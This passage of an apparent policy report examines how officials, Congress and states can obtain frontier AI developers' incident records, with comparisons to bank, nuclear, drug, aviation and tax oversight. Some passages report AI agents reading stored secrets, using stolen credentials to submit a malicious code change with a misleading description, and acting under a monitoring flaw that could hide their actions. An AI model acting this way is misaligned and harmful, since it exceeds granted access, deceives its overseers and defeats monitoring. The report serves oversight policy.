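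The reviewers did win one useful safeguard. At the start of their report, they assure readers that OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions", except where the text notes otherwise.

The excluded events may have been the most serious. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored secrets on 19 July, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. It adds that nobody outside had independently investigated that day's events. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The Indian Express that the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging the incident's severity.

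| Limit that METR and Redwood accepted | What a subpoena could test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI chose the dates and questions | Demand records from May and after 13 July; the recipient would have to justify withholding them |
| OpenAI could redact the published report | Demand the unredacted drafts and OpenAI's requests for changes |
| Transcripts stayed in OpenAI's offices | Demand copies, under security terms that a judge could settle |
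| No direct searches of OpenAI's systems | Demand details of how the company searched; the company would still do the searching |
| OpenAI made staff available by agreement | Take sworn testimony from people the official chooses |
| OpenAI had locked away the main model | Demand test results and records of the decision; a document subpoena probably could not make OpenAI run the model |

The Commission has a better chance of examining the locked model because it can order access for an evaluation, provided the AI Act covers unreleased research models.

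OpenAI imposed stricter terms in another pilot review, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine its monitoring system. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's devices and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. An official with compulsory powers can now specifically demand the 61-page report and the records of the fixes.

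In November OpenAI agreed to let in four outside assessors. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. Officials who negotiate voluntary access should ask for at least these terms.

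### Keeping records from the public

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but it does not apply to Congress. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An agency should therefore record any assurance in writing before the documents arrive.

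The FTC's governing statute offers stronger protection, exempting from FOIA any material the agency obtains through compulsory process in an investigation or that a company provides voluntarily in place of such process. FTC staff can still use the material in court, where a judge may let the public see it.

Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and loses their job. The FTC's statute and the Defense Production Act have similar penalties, but prosecutors rarely bring such cases. The Trade Secrets Act mainly covers government employees, so an agency that hires outside engineers to read logs should bind them to confidentiality by contract.

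California exempts three kinds of AI safety record from public-records requests: incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and reports from protected employees. The exemption is state law, so it does not bind a federal agency that receives a copy. The agency would have to rely on FOIA's exemptions to withhold it.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it against cyberattack and must delete it once they no longer need it. Journalists can ask for Commission documents under a separate transparency law, but the Commission can withhold them to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A later investigator may have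 to ask for deleted files again, so it is important to record which files an evaluator examined.

### Passing records on

A government office that receives a document from a developer may share it with another office. No US law gives AI safety records the special secrecy that covers bank examination reports. The table shows the main transfers the law allows.

| From | To | Allowed? | Main condition |
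|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Congressional committee or subcommittee | Yes | The FTC must immediately tell the company if it marked the material confidential |
| FTC | Individual member of Congress | Generally only what the public could get | The member needs a committee's authority for more |
| FTC | Federal or state law enforcement | Yes | The recipient certifies that it will keep the material confidential and use it only for law enforcement |
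| Commerce, under the Defense Production Act | Anyone outside the government | Only if the President finds that secrecy would harm national defence | Applies to material the company asked to keep confidential |
| Congressional committee | Other officials or the public | Yes | The committee's and chamber's own rules |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Yes | It must consider risks to trade secrets and security |
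| European Commission | National authorities applying the AI Act | Yes, if their work requires it | Article 78 binds the recipient |
| European Commission | Regulators outside the EU | Yes, if necessary | An agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality |

The transfer from an agency to Congress matters most, because it can give a closely guarded document to people who are free to publish it. FOIA's exemptions do not let an agency withhold anything from Congress. In *Exxon Corp. v. FTC* (1978), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to stop the FTC from giving Exxon's trade secrets to Congress. The court presumed that committees would act responsibly.

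Individual members of Congress are in a much weaker position. As Atkinson and colleagues explain, the Justice Department thinks the executive branch must accommodate a request only if it comes from a committee, subcommittee or chair acting with authority from the House or Senate. Representative Casar, for example, could not insist on seeing what OpenAI gave the FTC. A committee chair with jurisdiction could ask the FTC for it without subpoenaing OpenAI.

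Members of Congress have unusual freedom to publish what they receive, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects them from prosecution and lawsuits over their legislative acts. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the secret Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting and put the rest into its record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that neither he nor his aide could be questioned about the meeting, but the clause did not cover his arrangement with a private publisher. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Court held that the clause does not cover press releases or newsletters either.

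A member of Congress who wants to release a developer's logs therefore has more protection doing so in a committee hearing than by posting them on a website. Each chamber can still discipline members who break its rules. House rules, for example, forbid releasing evidence from a closed committee session unless the committee agrees. A developer worried about publication should ask for such a session before it hands over any material. An agreement signed by a single staff member would protect the developer much less, since the committee could still publish the material.

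### Reading rooms and other compromises

Officials and developers often settle on disclosing something less than a complete copy. Every such compromise makes part of the developer's answer harder to check, and officials should find out which part before agreeing.

Redacted copies are the easiest to guard, and an office can keep and reread them. But an official cannot tell from the copy alone whether a deletion hides a password or an embarrassing decision. It helps to list the reason for each deletion, or to let one trusted engineer compare the redacted version with the original. Replacing names with codes is usually better than deleting them, if each person or agent keeps the same code throughout so that readers can trace who knew what.

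In a reading room, officials can see the original but cannot take it away. American courts use a version of this for software. For example, the model order for patent cases in the federal court covering San Francisco lets the other side's experts inspect source code on a secured computer without internet access and request printed extracts. This works for finding a particular passage but works badly for reviewing more than a thousand long transcripts, unless officials may also run searches, save their results and use their own software.

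When the company controls the machine, an inspector's work can also be lost. In November 2024, the New York Times told a court that OpenAI engineers had erased search results the newspaper's lawyers and experts had saved on a computer OpenAI provided for inspecting training data. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folders and file names, so the newspaper had to repeat work. The newspaper said it had no reason to think the deletion was intentional, and OpenAI blamed a change the newspaper had requested. An official should insist on a separate backup that the company cannot alter.

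A developer may also want its lawyers present when officials examine its documents. In 2020, during a competition investigation, the president of the EU's General Court ordered the Commission to examine certain sensitive Facebook documents in a virtual data room, with as many Facebook lawyers present as officials. This protected employees' private information. It also let the company see which documents interested the investigators, and a developer could use that knowledge to prepare its witnesses.

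On-site review gives reviewers access to staff who can explain the records. Its main drawback is the time it takes. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, told The Indian Express that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they learned about some major concepts only on the last day. They would have published a different account if OpenAI had not invited them back. An official should agree with the developer on a right to return before the first visit.

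An office that wants an independent reading of a developer's transcripts needs its own budget, another developer's model, and permission to use that model on the premises. METR and Redwood relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had lied or deliberately misled them, noze reports. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a reader quoted an example in which an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a misleading description. The model that summarised the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. The reader also cited METR's estimate that the analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing at public prices, all at OpenAI's expense.

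A committee can also limit access to a few staff. Staff need security clearances to read classified material, but a developer's logs are not classified just because they are dangerous. For ordinary company records, the committee can choose its own readers and have them sign confidentiality undertakings. Members must then rely on their staff's description of records they have not seen. At least one of the chosen staff should be able to understand the logs, and both parties should be able to send someone, so that each can check the other's account.

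Companies sometimes ask to review a draft before officials publish it, which can catch factual errors and passwords still in use. The written terms should give the company a short deadline and state that the official decides what to change. They should also preserve the official's right to demand a full copy later, in case the restricted review leaves questions unanswered.

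## How other fields divide access among officials

In 2026 officials and AI developers mostly bargained over who could see what. Congress settled that question by statute for banks, nuclear plants, medicines, air accidents, tax returns and secret intelligence. Each field has its own rule for dividing access, and each rule has at least one documented failure.

### Banking: one examiner sees almost everything

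The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, charters national banks and generally examines them every 12 to 18 months. Its examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, even if they don't suspect wrongdoing. A bank that resists can face daily fines and eventually lose its charter.

The U.S. Code's *Limitation on visitorial powers* limits the power to inspect a national bank, known as visitorial power, to the courts, Congress, its authorised committees and bodies with authority under federal law. State examiners may check only whether the bank has handed over unclaimed property, such as forgotten accounts, and they need reasonable cause to believe that it has not.

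Banks accept such wide access partly because the results stay secret. Examination reports belong to the regulator, and a bank generally may not publish even its own. Banks can also show examiners their lawyers' advice without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else, a protection AI developers lack.

The Supreme Court has ruled twice on the limits on states' power to oversee national banks. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), it held that Michigan could not license or inspect a mortgage company owned by a national bank. Congress reversed that rule for subsidiaries in 2010.

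*Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009) is more relevant to AI. New York's attorney general had asked several national banks for unpublished lending data to find out whether they were charging Black and Hispanic borrowers more. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) claimed in a 2004 rule that only it could exercise visitorial powers over national banks, such as inspecting their records, unless federal law made an exception. The Supreme Court held that a state could sue a national bank for breaking state law and get evidence through discovery, but could not issue its own subpoenas before suing.

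If Congress applied the *Cuomo* rule to AI developers, Alabama would have to sue OpenAI before sending its 16 requests. New York had less need for a subpoena in *Cuomo* because federal law requires banks to publish mortgage data, and that data had prompted the attorney general's questions. Nobody publishes comparable data on AI incidents, so a state would often have too little evidence to sue.

Regulators can also restrict each other's access to information. One federal agency was the main regulator of Washington Mutual, a savings bank, and another, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), insured its deposits. Under an agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show that the bank posed a heightened risk before FDIC staff could join an examination. But the FDIC needed the bank's loan files to assess that risk, and the main regulator limited its access to them. In September 2008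 Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in US history. Two inspectors general criticised the arrangement in 2010, and the agencies then gave the FDIC more access.

### Nuclear power: inspectors who work at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. The regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the operator to give them a rent-free private office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors must follow the plant's security and radiation rules. A 1980 legal opinion summarised by the NRC also allowed plants to require an escort for visiting inspectors in the most sensitive areas.

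The NRC can also demand written answers under oath at any time to help it decide whether to change, suspend or revoke a licence. According to the NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for Collection of Information Under Oath or Affirmation*, staff may do this when they have identified a potential safety problem at one or more plants, even if they do not suspect a violation.

The NRC has to justify some of these demands. Under the rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, staff can check compliance with existing licence terms without giving reasons. Otherwise, the agency must first explain in writing why the safety issue justifies the burden on the company, and a senior official must approve staff requests. The eCFR's *Information requests* shows that the NRC's newer licensing rules keep the duty to give sworn answers.

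Sworn answers did not alert the NRC to corrosion at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In August 2001 the NRC warned operators about cracking at similar plants and asked them to inspect, by the end of the year, the tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's lid. The plant's operator, FirstEnergy, asked for three more months, and NRC staff relied on the company's information and let the plant run into February. In March 2002 workers found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, but the hole did not cause an accident.

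The company had restarted the plant in May 2000 without the complete cleaning and inspection of the lid that the NRC required. The Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* reports that the company admitted prosecutors could prove its employees knowingly misled the NRC. A jury later convicted a former manager, David Geisen, of making false statements about past inspections, according to the Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Convicted for Concealing Information*.

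The oath helped prosecutors punish the lie but did not help the NRC detect it. The plant's resident inspectors had also missed the corrosion, and the Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have found it. An AI inspector stationed at OpenAI could just as easily miss a problem in a log that nobody had told them to open.

The NRC (2026) announced in March that it would cut routine inspection hours by about 38% while keeping its resident inspectors. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cut with 25 years of data showing that some inspections used a lot of staff time and found very little. Critics had attacked the plan before the vote on it. An NRC employee told Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, that inspectors "have found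 stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to Japan's Fukushima disaster, where self-inspections had overlooked safety problems.

### Medicines: free entry, with some records off limits

Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can enter a drug factory at any reasonable time after showing their credentials and a written notice. They don't need to suspect a violation. Fleder's *Administrative Inspections by the Food and Drug Administration* explains that the agency uses inspections to gather the facts to decide whether a violation has occurred.

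The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* lets inspectors examine a drug maker's files, processes and controls that bear on a possible violation. It excludes financial data, prices, most sales and personnel data, and some research data. But the company cannot withhold the research it must report on new drugs or the qualifications of its technical staff. An AI law could similarly protect business information, such as salaries and customer prices, while giving officials safety evidence, such as test results and incident logs.

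Before leaving, FDA inspectors must give the company a written report of any insanitary conditions they saw and a receipt for any samples they took. The FDA can also ask for records before an inspection or instead of one, but it must describe the records it wants and explain why.

The statute does not require a warrant. A federal appeals court accepted warrantless inspections of drug makers in 1981, though the Supreme Court did not include the drug industry in its 2015 list of closely regulated industries. Refusing entry is a crime. Since 2012, a company also cannot lawfully sell drugs from a factory whose operator has refused an inspection, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the criminal penalty.

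The FDA cannot cite trade secrecy to withhold inspection records from congressional committees with jurisdiction. The public gets less, but under the rules in the eCFR, any record the FDA properly discloses to one member of the public is available to all, with exceptions that include trade secrets.

The exemptions have caused more trouble than the list of excluded records. The law exempts ordinary pharmacies from the wider records inspection. The New England Compounding Center held a pharmacy licence but shipped drugs nationwide like a manufacturer. When FDA inspectors visited in 2002, its owner stopped answering their questions and giving them records. Ten years later, its contaminated steroid injections caused a meningitis outbreak that killed more than 60 people. In 2013, Congress created a separate category for large compounders.

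The same provision exempts people who make drugs solely for research and not for sale. Legislators should be wary of copying this exemption for AI, because it could cover the model behind the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI describes as internal and never on sale.

### Aviation: an investigator separate from the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes safety rules and certifies aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot order changes. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1974 because an investigator may have to conclude that the regulator contributed to a crash.

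After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can enter the site, examine wreckage, inspect records and issue subpoenas. Airlines and manufacturers can join the investigation as "parties" and contribute engineers, but not lawyers. The NTSB decides what to investigate and what to publish, whereas METR and Redwood could decide neither at OpenAI.

Several rules encourage companies and pilots to speak openly. People suing for damages cannot use the NTSB's report as evidence. The NTSB publishes a transcript of the relevant parts of a cockpit recording, but not the audio. Officials could treat AI logs the same way, publishing a checked extract and keeping the original private. Pilots can report near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally cannot use a report to punish the pilot who made it, unless it concerns an accident or a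 crime.

The FAA must answer the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days but can reject them. In AI, by contrast, the Commerce Department both tests and restricts models.

Companies may not cooperate fully even with an independent investigator. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Two months later Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not named the workers who might have handled the panel. Boeing later said it could find no record of the work, and it had recorded over the security video. In June Boeing discussed the investigation with reporters without the NTSB's permission. The NTSB then cut off Boeing's access to investigative material and said it would subpoena the company's records.

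### Tax and intelligence: a few named legislators

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can examine a taxpayer's records without suspecting a violation, but Congress has tightly restricted who else may see a tax return. The chairs of the House Ways and Means Committee, the Senate Finance Committee and the Joint Committee on Taxation can each obtain any return with a written request, without a vote or a subpoena. If the return identifies a taxpayer, the committee must receive it in closed session unless the taxpayer consents. Other committees need a resolution of their chamber, and ordinary members have no right to request returns.

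An official who leaks a tax return can go to prison for up to five years. In January 2024 a judge gave the maximum sentence to Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor who had leaked the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people.

The law says the Treasury "shall furnish" a return to these committees, but Ways and Means waited more than three years for Trump's. Its Democratic chair, Richard Neal, asked for six years of returns in April 2019. The Treasury refused, and the dispute went through the courts until November 2022, about six weeks before Neal's party lost its House majority. The committee then voted to make the returns public, so the closed session did not keep them secret.

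Under this rule, a committee chair could get OpenAI's incident reports from a federal agency without negotiating with OpenAI. Casar would need a chair's help to get them, and so would a ranking member, because the law lets only chairs request returns.

The intelligence rule does include the minority party. The president must normally keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed, but can limit the most sensitive reports on covert action to eight people: the party leaders of each chamber and the chair and ranking member of each intelligence committee. The president has to give written reasons for the limit and, within 180 days, either tell the full committees or explain why the limit is still necessary. If a president does not comply, Congress's main remedy is to withhold money.

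The George W. Bush administration used similarly narrow briefings for its warrantless surveillance programme, although the law provides for them only in cases of covert action. In July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying he could not properly evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. He put a copy in a safe, and the public did not learn about the surveillance until The New York Times reported it in December 2005. Briefing eight politicians without their experts does little to check a secret programme. The problem would be worse with AI logs, because few members of Congress could interpret them without help.

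### The Office of Financial Research: ask other agencies first

Congress created the Office of Financial Research in 2010 to collect data on risks to the whole financial system. It can subpoena financial companies, but its director must first find in writing that the office needs the data and has coordinated with the company's main regulator. The office must also rely "whenever possible" on information that other agencies already collect. That makes a subpoena the last step, though the office doesn't quite have to exhaust every other source first.

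The office appears never to have issued one. In 2013 it published a study of the risks that asset managers might pose, which senators from both parties criticised. The office admitted in the study that it lacked data on the accounts that asset managers manage separately for large clients, but it had chosen not to use its legal power to obtain at least some of this data.

If an AI agency also had to ask other agencies first, OpenAI could avoid answering the same question for several offices. But the rule works only if another agency already has the information. In August 2026 no American agency seems to have had a full count of AI incidents, so an office seeking one would have spent weeks asking every other agency and learned very little.

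### The arrangements compared

| Field | Who may ask | What they get | Suspicion needed? | Sanction for refusal | Who else may see it | Documented failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | OCC examiners | Almost everything, including sworn testimony | No | Fines, loss of charter | Other bank regulators, authorised committees | The main regulator limited the FDIC's access to Washington Mutual |
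| Nuclear power | NRC | Continuous access to plants, sworn written answers | No, but some requests need written reasons | Fines, loss of licence | The public, for most inspection reports | Davis-Besse's operator misled the NRC |
| Medicines | FDA inspectors | Factories and relevant records, excluding listed categories | No | Prosecution, ban on selling the drug | Committees; the public, without trade secrets | A compounding pharmacy resisted inspection before a fatal outbreak |
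| Aviation | NTSB | Accident sites, wreckage, records, testimony | No, but normally an accident or incident must have happened | Court-enforced subpoena | FAA, and the public through reports | Boeing was slow to name workers after the 2024 panel failure |
| Tax | Chairs of three committees, asking the IRS | Any tax return | No | Lawsuit against the Treasury | Other committees with a resolution of their chamber | Neal waited more than three years for Trump's returns |
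| Intelligence | Eight congressional leaders, whom the president must inform | Reports on the most sensitive covert action | No | Loss of funding | The full intelligence committees, sometimes after a delay | Rockefeller could not consult experts on warrantless surveillance |
| Office of Financial Research | Its director | Data from financial companies | No, but the director must make a written finding | Court-enforced subpoena | Financial regulators | Its 2013 study lacked data that it had not compelled |

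### What frontier AI lacks

A bank needs a charter and a nuclear plant needs a licence, so their regulators can threaten to close them. No US developer needs a licence to train a model. If a developer refused to let an inspector in, officials would usually have to go to court.

AI inspectors would also have no past inspection results to work from. The NRC had 25 years of results when it chose which inspections to cut. The first AI inspectors would have to guess whether to spend a week reading logs, interviewing engineers or checking who has access to the training cluster.

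AI inspectors would also lack settled standards. A nuclear inspector can compare a valve with its specification. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) contrasted AI with medicine and noted that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. A year later, officials and developers still did not agree on what counts as an incident. Two competent inspectors could therefore read the same log and disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

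The lack of standards in AI is a weaker objection to inspection than it looks, because in other fields access came before standards. Federal examiners began visiting national banks in the 1860s, but bank regulators did not adopt a uniform rating system until 1979. They learned what to measure partly by examining many banks. The lack of standards is a good reason to be careful about letting inspectors shut down a model on their own judgement, but not to stop them from examining it.

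### Which rules carry over

Rules that restrict officials are the easiest to copy because they do not depend on a licence. Congress could let developers share legal advice with an AI regulator without losing their privilege, as banks can. It could make leaking an AI safety record a crime, as leaking a tax return is, and name the committees that may read such records in closed session. It could also require an agency, before making a burdensome request, to write down its reasons and check whether another agency has the answer. Together, these rules would cost little and would weaken several of developers' objections.

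A list of excluded records could also be applied to frontier AI developers, as could a requirement to give sworn written answers. The FTC can already demand such answers from companies that hold no licence, but it needs a court to enforce the demand.

An independent investigator does not need a licensing system either. In 1990 Congress created the Chemical Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB, to investigate accidents at chemical plants, most of which have no federal licence to operate. It can enter plants and issue subpoenas. Plane crashes and chemical explosions are hard to hide, but the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the intrusions. An AI investigator would also need a reporting duty, or it would often not know there was anything to investigate.

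The power to examine everything at any time does not transfer well to AI developers. Banks and nuclear plant operators accept it in order to be allowed to operate. A law that gave inspectors the same access to an AI developer that needs no license would have to respect the Fourth Amendment's limits on inspections. The European Commission can order access to models without licensing them, but it needs a separate decision each time.

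The FDA's ban on selling drugs from a factory that refuses inspection would only partly carry over to AI. A similar ban could work for a model that a company sells, but it would not affect a developer that used its model only internally.

Resident inspectors are the hardest to reproduce. Cost is not the obstacle, since placing two at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take only twelve people. The inspectors would need accounts on the company's internal systems, the right to open any log without asking permission, and an employer that the company could not dismiss. The outside assessors whom OpenAI agreed to admit in November come closest, but they are there at OpenAI's invitation.

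## Deciding who should hold which power

By December 2026, members of Congress had drafted several bills that would settle who may see a frontier developer's records, but Congress had passed none of them. Supporters will have to reintroduce any that do not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. The incoming Democratic majorities cannot legislate alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump can veto whatever passes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Senate at 56 to 44, which leaves Democrats four votes short.

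### The proposals in Congress

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would have CAISI certify private "independent verification organizations" to audit large developers. In July, they turned one part of the draft into a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

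The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Every frontier developer would report critical safety incidents to this official, and large developers would also send summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The very largest would have to hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. The Under Secretary could ask for the verifier's supporting materials and order an extra assessment after an incident, but would have no general subpoena power. If the verifier had not collected a particular log, the Under Secretary would probably have to order another assessment to get it.

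Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give officials much wider access. The Energy Secretary could ask developers for a model's code, training data and weights, and a developer that refused could not release the model. The bill does not require developers to report incidents, so the Energy Department would depend on its own tests to learn what to ask about.

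Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the framework would require developers to pass an independent audit before releasing a covered model, give qualified testers and auditors the access they need, and report incidents such as losing control of an agent. It is unclear which office would receive the reports.

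Officials would learn the least about incidents from the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. According to ExecutiveGov, it would direct the FTC to set standards for public reporting on training data, algorithms and the data companies collect when people use a model. Everyone would see the same reports, but they would not have covered the Hugging Face attack.

| Proposal | Who gains access | To what | Compulsion | Protection | Status in December 2026 |
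|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | CAISI-certified auditors; officials through reports | Risk frameworks, audits, incident reports | Legal duty | Covers employees who report problems | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | New Under Secretary; US attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in | Incident reports, risk summaries, verifiers' reports | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Need-to-know limits on incident reports; verifiers' reports exempt from FOIA | In two House committees |
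| Cantwell's framework | Government and independent testers, auditors | Models and whatever they need to investigate serious incidents | Audit required before release | Covers employees who report problems | Outline, not a bill |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | The public | Training data, algorithms, data collected in use | FTC standards | Unclear | Apparently no House vote |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Secretary | Code, training data, weights, design details | Ban on release; at least $1 million a day | Classified testing; no trade secrets clause | In a Senate committee |

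Neither bill appears to have moved since being referred to committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act's last action as its referral to two House committees on 23 July 2026, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists the Risk Evaluation Act's as its referral to a Senate committee on 29 September 2025. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, Obernolte still hoped in late November to pass his summer bill before 3 January. Vedomosti described a bill giving CAISI $100 million a year, which sounds more like the June draft than the FRONTIER Act.

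Senate leaders had been discussing a separate plan. It would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

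### One office or many

The best argument for a single office is the shortage of people who can read an agent's logs. If a dozen agencies each hired one or two, none would have a team. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper proposed something similar for Congress, a select committee to consolidate the discussion of AI, and that Senator Van Hollen supported him. Senator Ted Cruz, whose own committee would lose some of its work, said the idea "makes no sense."

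Kolt and colleagues argued that different agencies may be better placed to receive different information. A cybersecurity agency could take reports of hacking, and a biosecurity agency could take reports about pathogens. Relying on one office is also risky, because if it ignores a report, nobody else may know enough to act.

A legislature could have one office receive every report and require it to forward each one to the right specialists by a deadline. The FRONTIER Act designates a single recipient but imposes no such duty. It requires the Under Secretary to restrict incident reports to people who need to know, and it entitles no outside officials to copies except state attorneys general who opt in.

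### A technical institute or an enforcement agency

Developers probably speak more freely to an institute that cannot punish them, and its staff are more likely to understand what they are told. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a libertarian critique of Cantwell's framework, praises the framework's reliance on NIST because NIST's standards are usually voluntary and companies help to write them. But The National Law Review describes Cantwell's standards as enforceable, so Cato may be praising a voluntary approach that she does not intend.

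Advocates of enforcement doubt that goodwill is enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that an independent party must verify that developers meet the standards. It also notes that no independent private market for such verification exists yet. This is a problem for the FRONTIER Act because the bill's verification duty would not begin until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier able to do the work.

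Under the bill, private verifiers would examine the company and attorneys general would sue it, but the Commerce Department would both receive incident reports and have the power to restrict products. The reports would go to the Under Secretary, and the Commerce Secretary, who appoints the Under Secretary, could suspend the model. Anthropic's experience in June suggests that a developer would hesitate to tell Commerce more than the law required. Developers would be less hesitant if the reports went to an office outside Commerce, just as Congress separated air accident investigators from the aviation regulator.

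### Chairs, ranking members and ordinary members

The Justice Department thinks the executive branch has to accommodate only requests that carry a committee's authority, which favours committee chairs. The strongest argument for this position is that Congress has 535 voting members, any of whom could leak a trade secret or a working attack method. A committee can at least set rules for who reads a document and vote on whether to publish it.

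The events of 2026 give minority members a strong reply. The party in power has little reason to investigate a problem that its president denies, and Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" in September, according to FedScoop. Republicans become the minority in January, so they may soon see the value of minority access.

Giving a ranking member the same copy of a report as the chair, on the same day, adds one reader per committee and makes it much harder for the chair to suppress the report. Ordinary members have a weaker claim to raw logs. They could do most of their work with a count of incidents by company, which would have answered the question Casar's group asked in August.

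Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would get an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year from 2028, and a copy of any emergency order within three days. Even committee chairs would not get the incident reports themselves. Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) does better on this point. Developers would report to the Commerce Secretary, and according to De Mooy, Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident.

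### Washington or the states

Software companies want one national standard. The Business Software Alliance (2026) asked the Senate Commerce Committee for a law overriding what it called a patchwork of state laws. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that proponents of the June draft also argue that consistent rules would support innovation. The federal government also has people cleared to handle classified information about weapons and foreign hackers.

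The draft described in Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* would override state laws on model development for three years. Critics quoted in the article objected that this would stop states from writing stronger safety rules. The more practical argument for leaving power with the states is that they request information from developers when the federal government does not. In November, Democrats won attorney general offices in five states, including Iowa and Kansas, which are both suing OpenAI.

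The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on reporting incidents, auditing developers and disclosing catastrophic risks, with no three-year limit. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would override. In exchange, a state attorney general who opts in would receive the federal reports and could sue for penalties. General consumer protection laws would still apply, so Alabama could still send its subpoena.

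This is a reasonable bargain, except that the state's case would have to pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violation. An administration that favored the developer could file a case and settle it cheaply, and the state could do little about it.

The bill also leaves out the June draft's whistleblower protection, as the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out. An employee could report an incident confidentially but would have no new federal protection against being fired for it. Sponsors could fix this by restoring that language.

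### Routine access or suspicion first

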